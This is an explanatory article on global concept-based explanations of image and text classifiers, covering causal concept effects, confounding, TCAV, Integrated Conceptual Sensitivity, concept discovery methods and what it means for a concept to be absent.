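# Global concept-based explanations: whether the presence or absence of a concept causes a classifier's prediction

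## Classifiers, concepts and interventions

A global concept-based explanation is a statement of how much a property people can name, such as "stripes", "eyeglasses" or "a car in the picture", changes a trained classifier's output across a whole class or dataset. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019) imagine a medical model whose predictions depend on the lighting in the X-ray room. A hospital that knew this would not use the model. To find such a dependence, someone has to identify what causes the predictions in general, in terms a doctor would recognise, and distinguish it from what only tends to accompany them.

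### What a classifier takes in and puts out

An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a number, called the classifier score, for each class in a fixed set, such as "bicycle", "bus" and "dog". The score is usually a probability between 0 and 1, though some networks give an unbounded number, where a higher value means stronger evidence for the class. If the classes exclude one another, the prediction is the class with the highest score. If one photo can contain several of the listed things, each class is scored separately, so "bicycle" and "bus" can both have high scores. Text classifiers work the same way on words or fragments of words, with classes such as "abusive" and "not abusive".

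Training determines the function by adjusting the model's internal numbers until the scores match the labels on many examples reasonably well. Explanation starts after training, when these numbers no longer change and the same image always produces the same scores.

Anyone with access to a classifier can submit any image they can make, not only photos taken by a camera. The image could be a photo with a patch painted over, a photo with a dog pasted into the corner, or one generated by another program, and the classifier will still return a full list of scores. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, build their whole method on this alone. They assume that they can submit images and read the scores but cannot see inside the model, which they describe as the normal situation with deployed systems and commercial interfaces.

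Causes are easier to study in a classifier than in most other settings. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it from the same patient on the same morning, but a researcher can run a classifier on a photo, alter the photo, and run the classifier again. Any difference between the two scores comes from the alteration, because nothing else changed. It is still hard to alter the concept of interest and leave the rest of the photo unchanged.

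Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, insist on distinguishing the prediction, which is what the explanation is about, from the fact it is supposed to match. The image always causes the prediction "bicycle", but not the bicycle itself. If anything, the bicycle caused the image by standing in front of the camera. Wrong predictions have causes too, so an explanation of a classifier does not have to assume that the classifier is accurate.

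### Concepts

A concept, in the everyday sense, is a property of an input that people can name and recognise. The simplest kind is an object, such as a car, that a photo contains or lacks. A colour can also be a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much the colour red matters when a network classifies images as fire engines. In text, a concept is often a topic. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) cites work on how sensitive an abusive-language classifier was to anti-Asian hate speech connected with COVID-19, a new topic at the time. No single word defines that topic, and two posts about it can have hardly a word in common.

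The research literature defines "concept" rather loosely. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) repeats a textbook definition in which a concept can be a colour, an object "or even an idea", as long as it means something to the people who will read the explanation. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define it more exactly as a rule that gives every input a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Their example is wheels in a picture of a vehicle.

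A classifier receives pixels, but explaining its predictions in pixels has limits, partly because a pixel has no meaning by itself. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) makes meaningfulness a requirement. A patch of image that shows black and white stripes means something on its own, and means much the same to different people, while one grey dot does not. Findings about pixels are also hard to carry from one image to the next, since the pixel in row 40, column 112 may fall on a handlebar in one photo and on sky in another. A finding about a concept, such as "handlebars raise the score", can cover thousands of photos. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) argues that pixel weights can only show which parts of one particular image mattered, whereas people tend to reason by grouping similar cases together.

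There is some evidence that users also prefer explanations in terms of concepts. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app looked at several styles of explanation and favoured those that broke a bird into parts, because this resembled the way people reason and explain. However, they found the concepts too generic and the numbers attached to them unclear, and they tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their own photo to a list of parts. These preferences don't show whether a concept-based explanation is true of the model. Bjøru and colleagues warn that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it agrees with what they already expected, so anyone who picks explanations for clarity alone will tend to pick those that confirm expectations.

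Concepts are also harder to change than pixels. Changing a pixel only requires overwriting a number, but "car" is not one of the classifier's inputs, so changing whether a photo contains a car requires producing a different, believable photo, with thousands of pixels changed at once. However, Goyal and colleagues note that there are far fewer concepts to test than combinations of pixels.

### Cars and bicycles

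Goyal and colleagues motivate their paper with a thought experiment. Suppose that cars and bicycles very often occur together in the photos used to train a classifier, as they would in photos of city streets. Suppose also that the photos are varied enough, and the classifier powerful enough, that after training, cars make no difference to its "bicycle" score. We can check this by editing the cars out of photos of bicycles. The score stays virtually the same, so cars are not part of the reason this classifier outputs "bicycle".

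Suppose an analyst leaves the photos unedited, sorts them into those with cars and those without, and compares the average "bicycle" score of each group. The photos with cars have a much higher average because bicycles are more common in them. The averages are correct, but they don't show how cars affect the score, and she would be wrong to report that cars are a reason for the prediction.

Statisticians call this confounding. Two things vary together because of a third, so one of them appears to cause an outcome it does not affect. Here the third thing is the street, which brings cars and bicycles into the same frame. Such pairs are common in real photo collections. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) found that in COCO, a widely used set of everyday photos with labelled objects, at least nine in ten photos with a skateboard, surfboard, tennis racket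 or handbag also contain a person.

Things that merely appear alongside an object can affect its score. Shetty and colleagues erased objects from photos and filled the gaps with plausible background. In one photo of a desk, a "keyboard" classifier gave an unbounded score of 4.67 when they had erased the keyboard and left the monitors, but only 1.99 when they had erased the monitors and left the keyboard. For that classifier, on that photo, the monitors contributed more to the "keyboard" score than the keyboard did. This is weak evidence about keyboards in general, since it comes from a single photo that the researchers picked as an illustration.

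The imagined bicycle classifier and the real keyboard classifier both give higher scores to photos that contain the companion object. Sorting photos by whether the object is present would reveal only this shared pattern. Editing the photos would show that the object affects the score of only one classifier.

### Setting a concept from outside

An analyst who sorts images selects those that already contain cars. An analyst can also add cars to images or remove them, whatever the images contained before, and this is called an intervention. Goyal and colleagues and Bjøru and colleagues both use the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which marks an intervention with the word "do", as in do(car = present).

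When an analyst selects photos that contain a car, she also gets whatever usually surrounds cars, such as kerbs, traffic lights and bicycles. Inserting a car into a photo of a forest path adds the car without those surroundings. This edit is an intervention, meaning that it sets whether a concept is present independently of whatever normally determines its presence. Some concepts are easy to intervene on, such as brightness, which an editor can change by making every pixel lighter or darker. Objects are harder, and Goyal and colleagues mention methods ranging from pasting in a cropped bicycle to using a generative model, a program that has learned to produce images.

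An intervention can apply to images in general ("suppose every photo had a car") or to one particular image. Intervening on a particular image produces a counterfactual input, the version of that image that would have existed had the car been absent and everything independent of the car stayed the same. Much of explainable AI uses "counterfactual explanation" differently, to mean a similar input that gets a different prediction. To find one, you start with the prediction and look for a change that would flip it. A counterfactual input in the causal sense comes from changing the concept, which may well leave the prediction the same, as it does for the bicycle photos. To avoid confusion, Bjøru and colleagues call the prediction-flipping kind "contrastive".

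Without the car, its shadow and its reflection in the shop window would also be gone. The wall behind it would be visible, perhaps with a bicycle leaning there, but the weather would be the same. Working out such differences in a principled way requires an account of what depends on what. A structural causal model gives this account as equations. Each variable has one equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out.

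In a small structural causal model for the street photos, the kind of place (city street, forest path) might depend only on noise. The presence of a car and the presence of a bicycle would each depend on the place and on separate noise. The image depends on the place, the car, the bicycle, and further noise for camera angle and light, and the classifier score depends only on the image. The place is a confounder because it affects both the car and the bicycle. To intervene on the car, one replaces its equation with "present" or "absent" and recomputes the image and the score. The bicycle keeps its value because it does not depend on the car.

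Computing a counterfactual input takes one more step. We first infer from the actual photo the noise values that must have produced its particular street, light and angle. We then hold those values fixed, change the equation for "car" to remove the car, and recompute the image. The first step ensures that the result shows the same street on the same afternoon, rather than just any street without a car.

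Goyal and colleagues draw this model as a diagram in which arrows run from the concepts to the image and from the image to the classifier's output. They make the last arrow thick because it represents the classifier itself, which anyone with access can run. The arrows from concepts to image represent how photos come about in the world, including which objects appear together, how light falls and what cameras do. Nobody has the equations for this process, and having to approximate them causes most of the difficulty in measuring a concept's effect.

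### The aim set in 2019

Goyal and colleagues responded to a method by Kim and colleagues (Been Kim is an author of both papers) that condenses a concept's influence on a class, such as the influence of stripes on "zebra", into a single number. That number was already short and covered a whole class, but Goyal and colleagues objected that it could be high for a concept that is only correlated with the real cause. They aimed to explain a classifier globally and in terms of concepts, by stating succinctly whether the presence or absence of a concept "caused the model's prediction". The word "whether" is a guess, because their sentence has a gap at that point and "how" would also fit. "Whether" would imply a yes-or-no answer, while the measure they propose gives an amount.

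The explanation must be global, causal and succinct. It must be global, meaning that it covers a class or a dataset, because a decision to deploy a model applies to all the inputs the model will receive. It must be causal, meaning that the presence or absence of the concept changes the classifier's output when everything else is equal. It must also be succinct, and Goyal and colleagues say that global explanations give more succinct information than explanations of single images. One number per concept is short, but it is unclear from the term alone whether a table of such numbers for two hundred concepts would still be succinct.

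A causal explanation of a classifier should identify what causes its predictions, which may differ from what causes the outcome being predicted. A medical example from Bjøru and colleagues can obscure this difference. They write that age or economic status may correlate with a diagnosis while the true cause is the water that the patients drink. A classifier trained on those patients' records might still respond to age, and age would then be a cause of its predictions even though it doesn't cause the disease. On the distinction that Bjøru and colleagues draw, a correct causal explanation of that classifier would include age, and a doctor would be right to find the classifier's reliance on age alarming.

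Researchers still consider the goal unmet. Canizales and Gopinath (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, say that existing concept methods either establish no causal link to the prediction or can handle only one concept at a time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, warns that a concept-based explanation can appear correct and still mislead. Russo and colleagues build a global explanation from individual images. They erase one object from an image, record how far the predicted class's score falls, repeat this for other objects and images, and then pool the results to describe the whole classifier.

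## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole dataset

A saliency map, a popular way to explain an image classifier, marks which pixels of one photo most affected the classifier's output for that photo. A global concept-based explanation covers a whole dataset and is given in terms of concepts instead of pixels.

### How a saliency map is made

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. Given a trained classifier and a photo of a zebra, we choose a class to explain, such as "zebra". We run the photo through the network and note the score for that class, usually the unbounded score before it is converted to a probability. For every pixel, we compute the derivative of that score with respect to the pixel's value, which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives, so one backward pass gives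 the derivatives for all the pixels at once. We then draw these derivatives as an image the same shape as the photo, bright where the derivative is large.

The map shows which pixels in this photo would change the "zebra" score most if they changed slightly, which isn't quite the same as showing which pixels produced the score. *CRAFT* (2023), a paper on extracting concepts from networks, points out that a gradient describes the model only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the photo, and that the gradients of large vision models are noisy. When the score is already near its maximum, a small change to the stripes may barely affect it, even though removing them would make it collapse.

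Integrated Gradients, a later technique, deals with this last problem. It starts from a baseline image that is supposed to contain no information, often a plain black one, and blends it linearly into the real photo. Each pixel's importance is its change in value from baseline to photo, multiplied by the average derivative along the way. Suppose a toy classifier adds the brightness of two pixels and caps the total at 1, and both pixels have brightness 1. At the photo, both derivatives are zero because the total is well over the cap, so a plain gradient map would be blank. Along the path from black, each derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each pixel therefore gets 0.5, and the two add up to the full difference in score between the photo and the baseline, a property called completeness. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and a different choice gives a different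 map.

### Scope and vocabulary

A concept-based explanation of a whole dataset can show whether stripes raise the "zebra" score across photos of zebras. Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure this. They use example photos with and without stripes to learn a concept activation vector, which is a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which a small step in that direction raises the "zebra" score. It describes zebra photos as a group and does not locate the stripes in any of them.

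It is easy to run these two differences together and treat "local" as another word for pixels and "global" as another word for concepts. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, place concept-based methods within global explanation, although their own method also scores the concepts in single photos. Bjøru and colleagues keep the two apart. Scope is how many inputs an explanation covers, from one to the whole dataset with subgroups in between, and vocabulary is whether it speaks of data features or concepts. Each scope can go with each vocabulary:

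| | Pixels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Local: one photo** | Gradient saliency map, Integrated Gradients | Fall in the score after erasing one named object from one photo |
| **Global: a class or dataset** | The weights of a logistic regression on pixels | TCAV score |

The bottom-left cell is the least familiar. Logistic regression multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a picture of its weights shows how each pixel position affects the score in every image. Such a picture can be informative for scanned digits that are all centred and the same size, but it would mean little for street photos. A deep network has no single weight per pixel to draw.

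### Why many maps do not add up to a summary

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) notes that simply averaging saliency maps fails to give a global explanation, because pixel positions don't correspond from one photo to the next. An analyst could instead look through the maps and summarise what she sees. Kim and colleagues give the example of saliency maps for two cat photos, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. She can't tell from these maps whether ears matter for "cat", because she doesn't know how to weigh one picture against the other, and neither map was made to test the importance of ears.

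A map also shows where the important pixels are, without showing what the model responded to there. In slides for a seminar at Warsaw University of Technology, Puścian (2026) gives the example of a heat map that highlights a mouth. The model may have responded to the shape of the smile or to the whiteness of the teeth, and both concepts occupy the same pixels. *CRAFT* shows a real case, in which a network wrongly finds a shovel in a photo and the map of important pixels gives no clue why. (Things missing from a photo are a further problem, since they have no pixels to highlight.)

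So the viewer has to supply the concept. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue against asking users to do this, because people tend to see what they already believe and it is unclear how the concepts they imagine relate to what the model computes. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the regions they would have marked for a given class. If that is right, the problem is worse, because a viewer who sees a highlighted mouth and would have marked the mouth for its smile will conclude that the model detects smiles.

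### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can judge from saliency maps how much a model relies on a concept. They collected photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each picture, so that a network could learn to classify by the photo, the caption, or both. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. In one training set, every caption matched its photo. In another, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit".

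The researchers tested each network on photos without captions to find out what it had learned. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the photo. This test gives a reasonable approximation of the ground truth. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the photo than on the caption.

They then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used the two networks with 0% and 100% wrong captions. Each person did six tasks on one network, covering the three classes with two types of saliency map, one of them Integrated Gradients. Each task showed four photos with their maps. The person rated how important the photo and the caption each were to the model on a 10-point scale, and also gave a confidence rating.

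People who saw the maps identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For cabs, people who saw maps of the network with correct captions wrongly thought the caption mattered more. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led people to the correct answer, the other type did not.

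The experiment dates from 2017 and used only two map types, three classes and two networks built for the purpose. The comparison with TCAV is also uneven. Kim and colleagues report that TCAV scores tracked the ground truth closely, but they interpreted the scores themselves and did not show them to a second group of 50 people.

Later human tests had more mixed results, but they addressed a different question and so aren't replications. *CRAFT* used a benchmark in which people study some photos with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output on new photos. "Utility" is their average accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so 1 means no benefit. When the task was to tell huskies from wolves, and the model had a bias to discover, plain gradient maps scored 1.06, Integrated Gradients 1.15, Grad-CAM (a coarser heat map) 1.34, and CRAFT's own concepts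 1.53. On fossil leaves, most methods gave a gain of 5 to 15%. On two species of fox, which people found hard to tell apart even with help, no method improved accuracy over having no explanation, and CRAFT's concepts scored 0.87.

Saliency maps can therefore help people, at least for some models and some questions. A plausible reason for the husky result is that the background is the telling cue in those photos, so knowing which region the model uses is almost enough. Location should also have been enough in the caption experiment, since the words were at the bottom of the picture, but people still failed. The fox result is also evidence against simply preferring concept-based explanations to pixel-based ones.

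### Confounding and the single image

Goyal and colleagues also argue that most local pixel methods avoid the confounding that makes cars look like a reason for a "bicycle" score. A local method explains the output for one photo, and that photo's pixels completely determine the output. No other photos enter the calculation, so a correlation between cars and bicycles across photos cannot affect it. A global method summarises many photos, and correlations across them can distort the summary.

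The argument seems right for gradient maps, but it compares local pixel methods with global concept methods, so scope and vocabulary change together. The other two combinations suggest that vocabulary accounts for much of the difference in confounding. The weights of a logistic regression on pixels are global, yet confounding doesn't make them a distorted description of the model, because changing a pixel by one unit changes the unbounded score by exactly its weight in every image. (The weights may reflect correlations in the training data, but then the model does use those correlations.) A local concept score can be confounded. If an analyst learns a "car" direction from photos of cars in streets, the direction will partly encode streets, even when she applies it to one photo. Schrouff and colleagues list this among the limits of concept vectors.

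Goyal and colleagues also mention an exception among pixel methods, which they leave to future work. Some methods measure a region's importance by removing it and seeing how the score changes, and some of these use a model trained on data to fill the gap with plausible content. Suppose we erase a car from a street photo, and the fill-in model has learned from similar photos that bicycles often stand in such places. It may paint a bicycle into the gap. The "bicycle" score then rises, and the map wrongly shows that the car was lowering it, although the classifier had ignored the car. The correlation between cars and bicycles has entered the explanation of a single photo through the fill-in model.

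Grobrügge and colleagues warn that both learned generators and older methods, which fill the gap by extending the surrounding pixels inwards, may restore the content the analyst meant to remove. If we erase a bicycle and the program paints in another one, the classifier's score hardly changes and the bicycle looks unimportant.

A grey patch avoids both errors, but no colour is neutral to a classifier, and the patch itself may affect the prediction. Grobrügge and colleagues pass the mask through the network with the photo, so that later layers ignore whatever depends only on hidden pixels. They leave a narrow band around each region visible to the first layer, because a small object such as a tyre would otherwise lose its outline. Local pixel methods therefore avoid confounding as long as they use only the photo's own pixels, but less reliably when they have to generate new ones.

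### Joining Integrated Gradients with concept vectors

TCAV computes a local quantity for each photo, the rate at which the class score rises along the concept vector, before it takes a share over the class. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, nonetheless treats TCAV as mainly a global method and tests it only in that role. Schrouff and colleagues explain that the per-photo number is a gradient, so the same steep slope could go with a rise in the score from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. TCAV avoids this problem of scale by keeping only the sign, but that discards the difference between a concept that matters a great deal and one that barely matters.

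Their remedy, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), applies the path idea inside the network. We take the photo's activations at some layer, choose baseline activations, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the photo. At each point we measure how fast the class score changes along the concept vector, and we average these rates. ICS is this average multiplied by the distance between the photo and the baseline in the concept's direction. If the baseline is the photo's own activations with some amount of the concept subtracted, ICS simplifies to the score with the concept minus the score without it. The global explanation is the average ICS over many photos, so the local and global numbers are in the same units and an analyst can compare them directly.

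Schrouff and colleagues checked this on images where they knew the right answer. One set contained red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical. A small network trained to classify orientation reached 100% accuracy on new images. Colour was independent of orientation, so it was irrelevant to the task, but TCAV still gave significant scores for colour in two of the network's three layers. ICS scores for individual images were near zero for colour. For orientation, they were about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

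The second set had everyday objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, with one network trained to classify the object and another to classify the scene. A good method should rate "dog" as important to the first network and unimportant to the second. TCAV tended to give irrelevant concepts scores of 0 or 1, when they should get about 0.5. ICS gave irrelevant concepts scores close to zero and relevant ones positive scores.

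These results are good evidence that averaging sizes works better than counting signs. They provide little evidence about confounding, because Schrouff and colleagues balanced both sets so that no concept was correlated with another. ICS also needs enough example photos to learn a reliable concept vector. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the ratio of examples to layer size from 30 to 0.1, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts on the bars fell from 45% to 15%.

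In a user study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 images and guessed whether a network would label each one "zebra". All participants got basic information about the model.

| Explanations shown | People | Average accuracy | Agreement between people (kappa; 1 = full, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

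Global explanations didn't help, and may have hurt slightly (p = 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests). Adding local ones helped a lot. However, the comparison may be unfair to global explanations. The task was to predict the output for particular images, many of them chosen as edge cases that people found hard to label, and Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that this favours local information. The local scores also came from the model's processing of the same image, so they could reveal the answer. For an image of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, the model's answer was "not zebra" and every concept scored zero, and some participants wondered whether they could read zeros as a "no". No group saw local explanations alone, so we can't tell how much the global ones contributed to the 0.82. On the 11 images that the model got wrong, accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which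 was not statistically significant.

### Methods that find their own concepts

TCAV and ICS require someone to think of a concept, such as "stripes", and collect examples of it. Other methods search the network's activations for recurring patterns, which people then name. Several of these methods use the patterns to connect explanations of single predictions with explanations of a whole dataset.

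*CRAFT* cuts photos that the model assigns to one class into patches and records the activations for each patch. It then looks for a small set of patterns that can be added in varying amounts to approximate all these activations. Each pattern is a candidate concept. The global part of the explanation identifies which concepts the model responds to. CRAFT varies the amounts at random and measures how much of the resulting variation in the model's output involves each concept, alone or in combination with others. The local part is a separate saliency map for each concept, showing where it appears in a given photo. In the husky task, leaving out the local maps lowered utility from 1.53 to 1.38, so most of the benefit remained.

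Multi-dimensional concept discovery, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, ties the scopes together with arithmetic. In many image networks the last step is linear: the network multiplies a list of activations φ by a list of weights w for the class, adds up the products and adds a constant. Vielhaben and colleagues group similar activations and treat each group's set of directions as one concept. They can then split φ into one part per concept plus a remainder, and because the last step is linear, the score splits the same way:

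score = φ₁·w + φ₂·w + … + φ_rest·w + constant

Each term is the local relevance of one concept in one photo. To measure global relevance, w itself is split in the same way, and the length of each part is the relevance of that concept to the class. In an example photo of a police van, the patterns resemble windows and livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The windows and livery contribute most to this photo's score and also matter most for the class.

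The terms always add up to the score, but only because the sum includes the remainder. In the police van example, Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts so that the concepts covered half of w (by squared length), which leaves the other half in the unnamed remainder. The global figure is a length, so it can't be negative and doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. It also depends only on the weights, so a concept can rank high even if it hardly ever appears in the dataset.

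People found these concepts hard to tell apart. Grobrügge and colleagues kept the same calculations but formed the concepts from regions outlined by Segment Anything, a program that separates a photo into objects and parts. They showed 41 people a photo with one region highlighted and asked which of five groups of example regions it belonged to. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time with the new method, 31% with the original method, and 43% with an earlier method that used cruder segments. One of the concepts found for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. The study shows that people recognise the concepts, but this doesn't establish that the concepts cause the predictions.

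Grobrügge and colleagues masked the concepts in 500 photos, starting with the most relevant, and accuracy fell faster than with the two older methods. This is some evidence that the rankings reflect what the model relies on. But Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method that lumps the whole object into one "concept" would produce the steepest fall in this type of test, yet explain nothing beyond what a saliency map shows.

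Using outlined regions also brings back the problem of the mouth and the teeth. *ConceptScope* (2025) criticises the method of Grobrügge and colleagues for missing textures, colours and subtypes, which don't have outlines of their own. That method finds "airplane" and "sky". *ConceptScope* uses a second network, trained to break activations into many separate units, and finds "military aircraft" and "landing". *CE-FAM* (2025) instead gives each concept its own map, and so its own region, by combining the network's activation maps with different weights. More specific concepts make a local explanation more informative, but they also lengthen the global list.

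### What local explanations do better

According to Goyal and colleagues, global explanations are for judging how robust a model is and whether to deploy it, and local explanations are for investigating particular predictions. Contesting a decision also calls for a local explanation. If a bank's classifier turns down a loan application, the applicant needs to know what counted against her. A long credit history may raise the score on average across all customers, but her case may be an exception. The average effect can even be zero if a concept helps half of the applicants and harms the other half equally.

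Local explanations can also reveal such exceptions to someone who already has the global explanation. In Schrouff and colleagues' zebra photos, "striped" scored higher when the animal was close to the camera, and "horse" mattered more when it was far away and its stripes were harder to see. A class-wide average would have hidden this pattern, though the researchers picked the photos by hand, so the photos only illustrate the pattern and don't establish it.

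The rejected applicant is also likely to ask why she was refused rather than approved, a narrower question than what influenced her score overall. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) addresses such questions for image classifiers. For each input, it scores concepts by how far they favour the predicted class over a chosen alternative. A concept that raises both classes' scores equally would be important in an ordinary explanation, but it would not help her understand why the model predicted one outcome over the other.

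## When a concept counts as present or absent

Any measurement of a concept's effect compares inputs that have the concept with inputs that lack it, so the analyst has to decide which inputs have it. For "car", this is hard when a photo shows only a wing mirror, or a toy car on a shelf. Deciding what the same photo should look like without the car is even harder. Two analysts who test the same concept on the same classifier can report different effects because they made these decisions differently.

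### Ways to specify a concept

The most direct way to decide whether a concept is present is to have people label the inputs. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, lists attributes for each face, and Goyal and colleagues take "eyeglasses" and "blonde hair" from that list. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes single units of an image network, where a unit is one of the numbers that an inner layer computes. It uses finer labels, from photos in which annotators marked the pixels that show any of 1,105 concepts, such as water, a river or a football field. A concept is then present where an annotator marked it. This is close to the everyday meaning of "present", but it only works for concepts on the annotators' list. One unit seemed to detect vertical rails, which were not on the list, and the search for a description returned "cradle or autobus or fire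 escape".

An analyst can also define a concept with examples. Kim and colleagues collect photos that show the concept, sometimes only 30 from an image search, and contrast them with random photos. The concept counts as present when an input's activations resemble those of the examples more than those of the random photos. Anything else the examples share also becomes part of the concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked photos of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three all showed pinstripes, perhaps because so many of the example photos showed suits and ties. Random photos also represent absence imperfectly, since some of them may contain the concept.

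*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* describes a procedure that finds concepts without anyone choosing them in advance. It cuts each photo of a class into pieces at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 pieces), stretches every piece to the classifier's input size, and groups pieces with similar activations. Each group is a concept. To find the concepts in a new photo, the researchers cut it up in the same way and assign each piece to the group with the closest examples. Every piece is assigned to a group, so a concept counts as present even if the match is poor.

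The groups made sense to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd image out of six 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about what to call the groups. On average, 56% described a group with its most common word or a synonym, and for one group 19 people wrote "human" or "person" while 8 wrote "face" or "head". The name matters because removing a face from a photo is a different edit from removing a person.

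A short phrase can also specify a concept. This approach uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which turns pictures and text into vectors so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) fits a linear map from another classifier's activations to CLIP's vectors, then measures how closely a photo's mapped vector aligns with the phrase's vector. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe a classifier's features in words. Nobody has to gather or label photos of the concept, but the result depends on what CLIP associates with the phrase.

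Presence also becomes a matter of degree. *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures it by how far the photo's vector extends in the direction of the phrase's vector. Canizales and Gopinath use the cosine of the angle between the two, which they call the concept's strength. They first subtract averages from both kinds of vector, because CLIP's picture and text vectors otherwise lie in separate parts of the space. Strength can be positive, zero or negative. A negative value means the photo's vector points away from the phrase's, so a photo of the open sea might have a negative strength for "countryside".

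### Directions and regions

A concept activation vector comes from a flat boundary through the space of activations, with the concept present on one side and absent on the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that we have no reason to expect a flat boundary to separate the two, because the network wasn't trained to separate inputs by concept. In their example, a network learns to classify tigers, lions, cows and zebras, but isn't trained to separate striped animals from the rest.

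Suppose there are only two activations, with tigers clustered around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one cluster from the other three, so the network can distinguish the four animals. But no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows), because both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0).

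Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which may consist of several separate patches. They score each point in activation space by its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to the examples without it. The score is positive near the tigers and zebras, negative near the lions and cows, and about zero for points that are far from all the examples or equally close to both kinds. They then fit a classifier with a curved boundary to the same examples. This classifier labels every point "present" or "absent", even points unlike any of the examples.

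Their global score for a class and a concept is the share of the class's inputs that fall inside the region. They measured how well this score and the TCAV score correlated with the share of each class that annotators had marked as having the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for the region score and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds.

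This is good evidence that regions detect concepts better than directions do. It is less fair as a comparison of explanations, because the region score estimates how common the concept is in the class, whereas TCAV measures how the class score changes with more of the concept. The region score could be 1 for a concept that appears in every photo of a class even if the network's last layer doesn't use it.

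### Four meanings of "absent"

In the simplest sense, a concept is absent from a photo if the photo isn't labeled with it. The photos without a car are those in which nobody labeled one, and they also tend to lack the things that usually appear with cars.

"Absent" can also mean removed, as when an analyst deletes a car from a photo and fills the gap. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that this always changes the surroundings to some extent. In one test, Goyal and colleagues avoid having a gap to fill by pasting a cut-out object onto photos of bathrooms and showers and using the original photos as the versions without the object. The pasted object still hides part of the room, so the two versions differ in more than the object.

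A third meaning of "absent" is that an alternative has replaced the concept. Goyal and colleagues made artificial images that each show one bar, either red or green, so "not red" means green. To measure the effect of "male" on a "doctor" classifier, they would ideally replace each male doctor with a female doctor dressed and positioned in the same way. Similarly, Kim and colleagues learn a concept vector for "striped" by contrasting striped photos with photos of dots and meshes, and the vector distinguishes striped inputs from dotted or meshed ones.

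Erasure, the fourth meaning, changes the network's activations rather than the photo, so that later layers can no longer detect the concept. Canizales and Gopinath define it as setting the concept's strength to zero while keeping all other strengths the same, although they note that in practice the others may change too. Strengths can be negative or positive, so zero is a middle value. In one of their examples, a network stops predicting "ship" when they erase both "bay", which had a positive strength, and "countryside", which had a negative one. Erasing "countryside" raised its strength to zero, so the activations no longer indicated that the scene was *not* countryside.

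These meanings come apart for quite ordinary concepts:

| | Labelled as missing | Removed and filled in | Replaced by a rival | Erased from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red (a bar)** | Other bars, of whatever colours the dataset has | The same bar in some neutral colour, such as grey | The same bar in green | No signal for red, and no other colour in its place |
| **Night (a street)** | Other streets, by day | Not possible, as night has no outline to cut along | The same street by day | Neither night nor day |
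| **A parked car** | Other streets without a car | The same street with invented pavement | The same street with a van | The street, with no sign of the car or of what is behind it |

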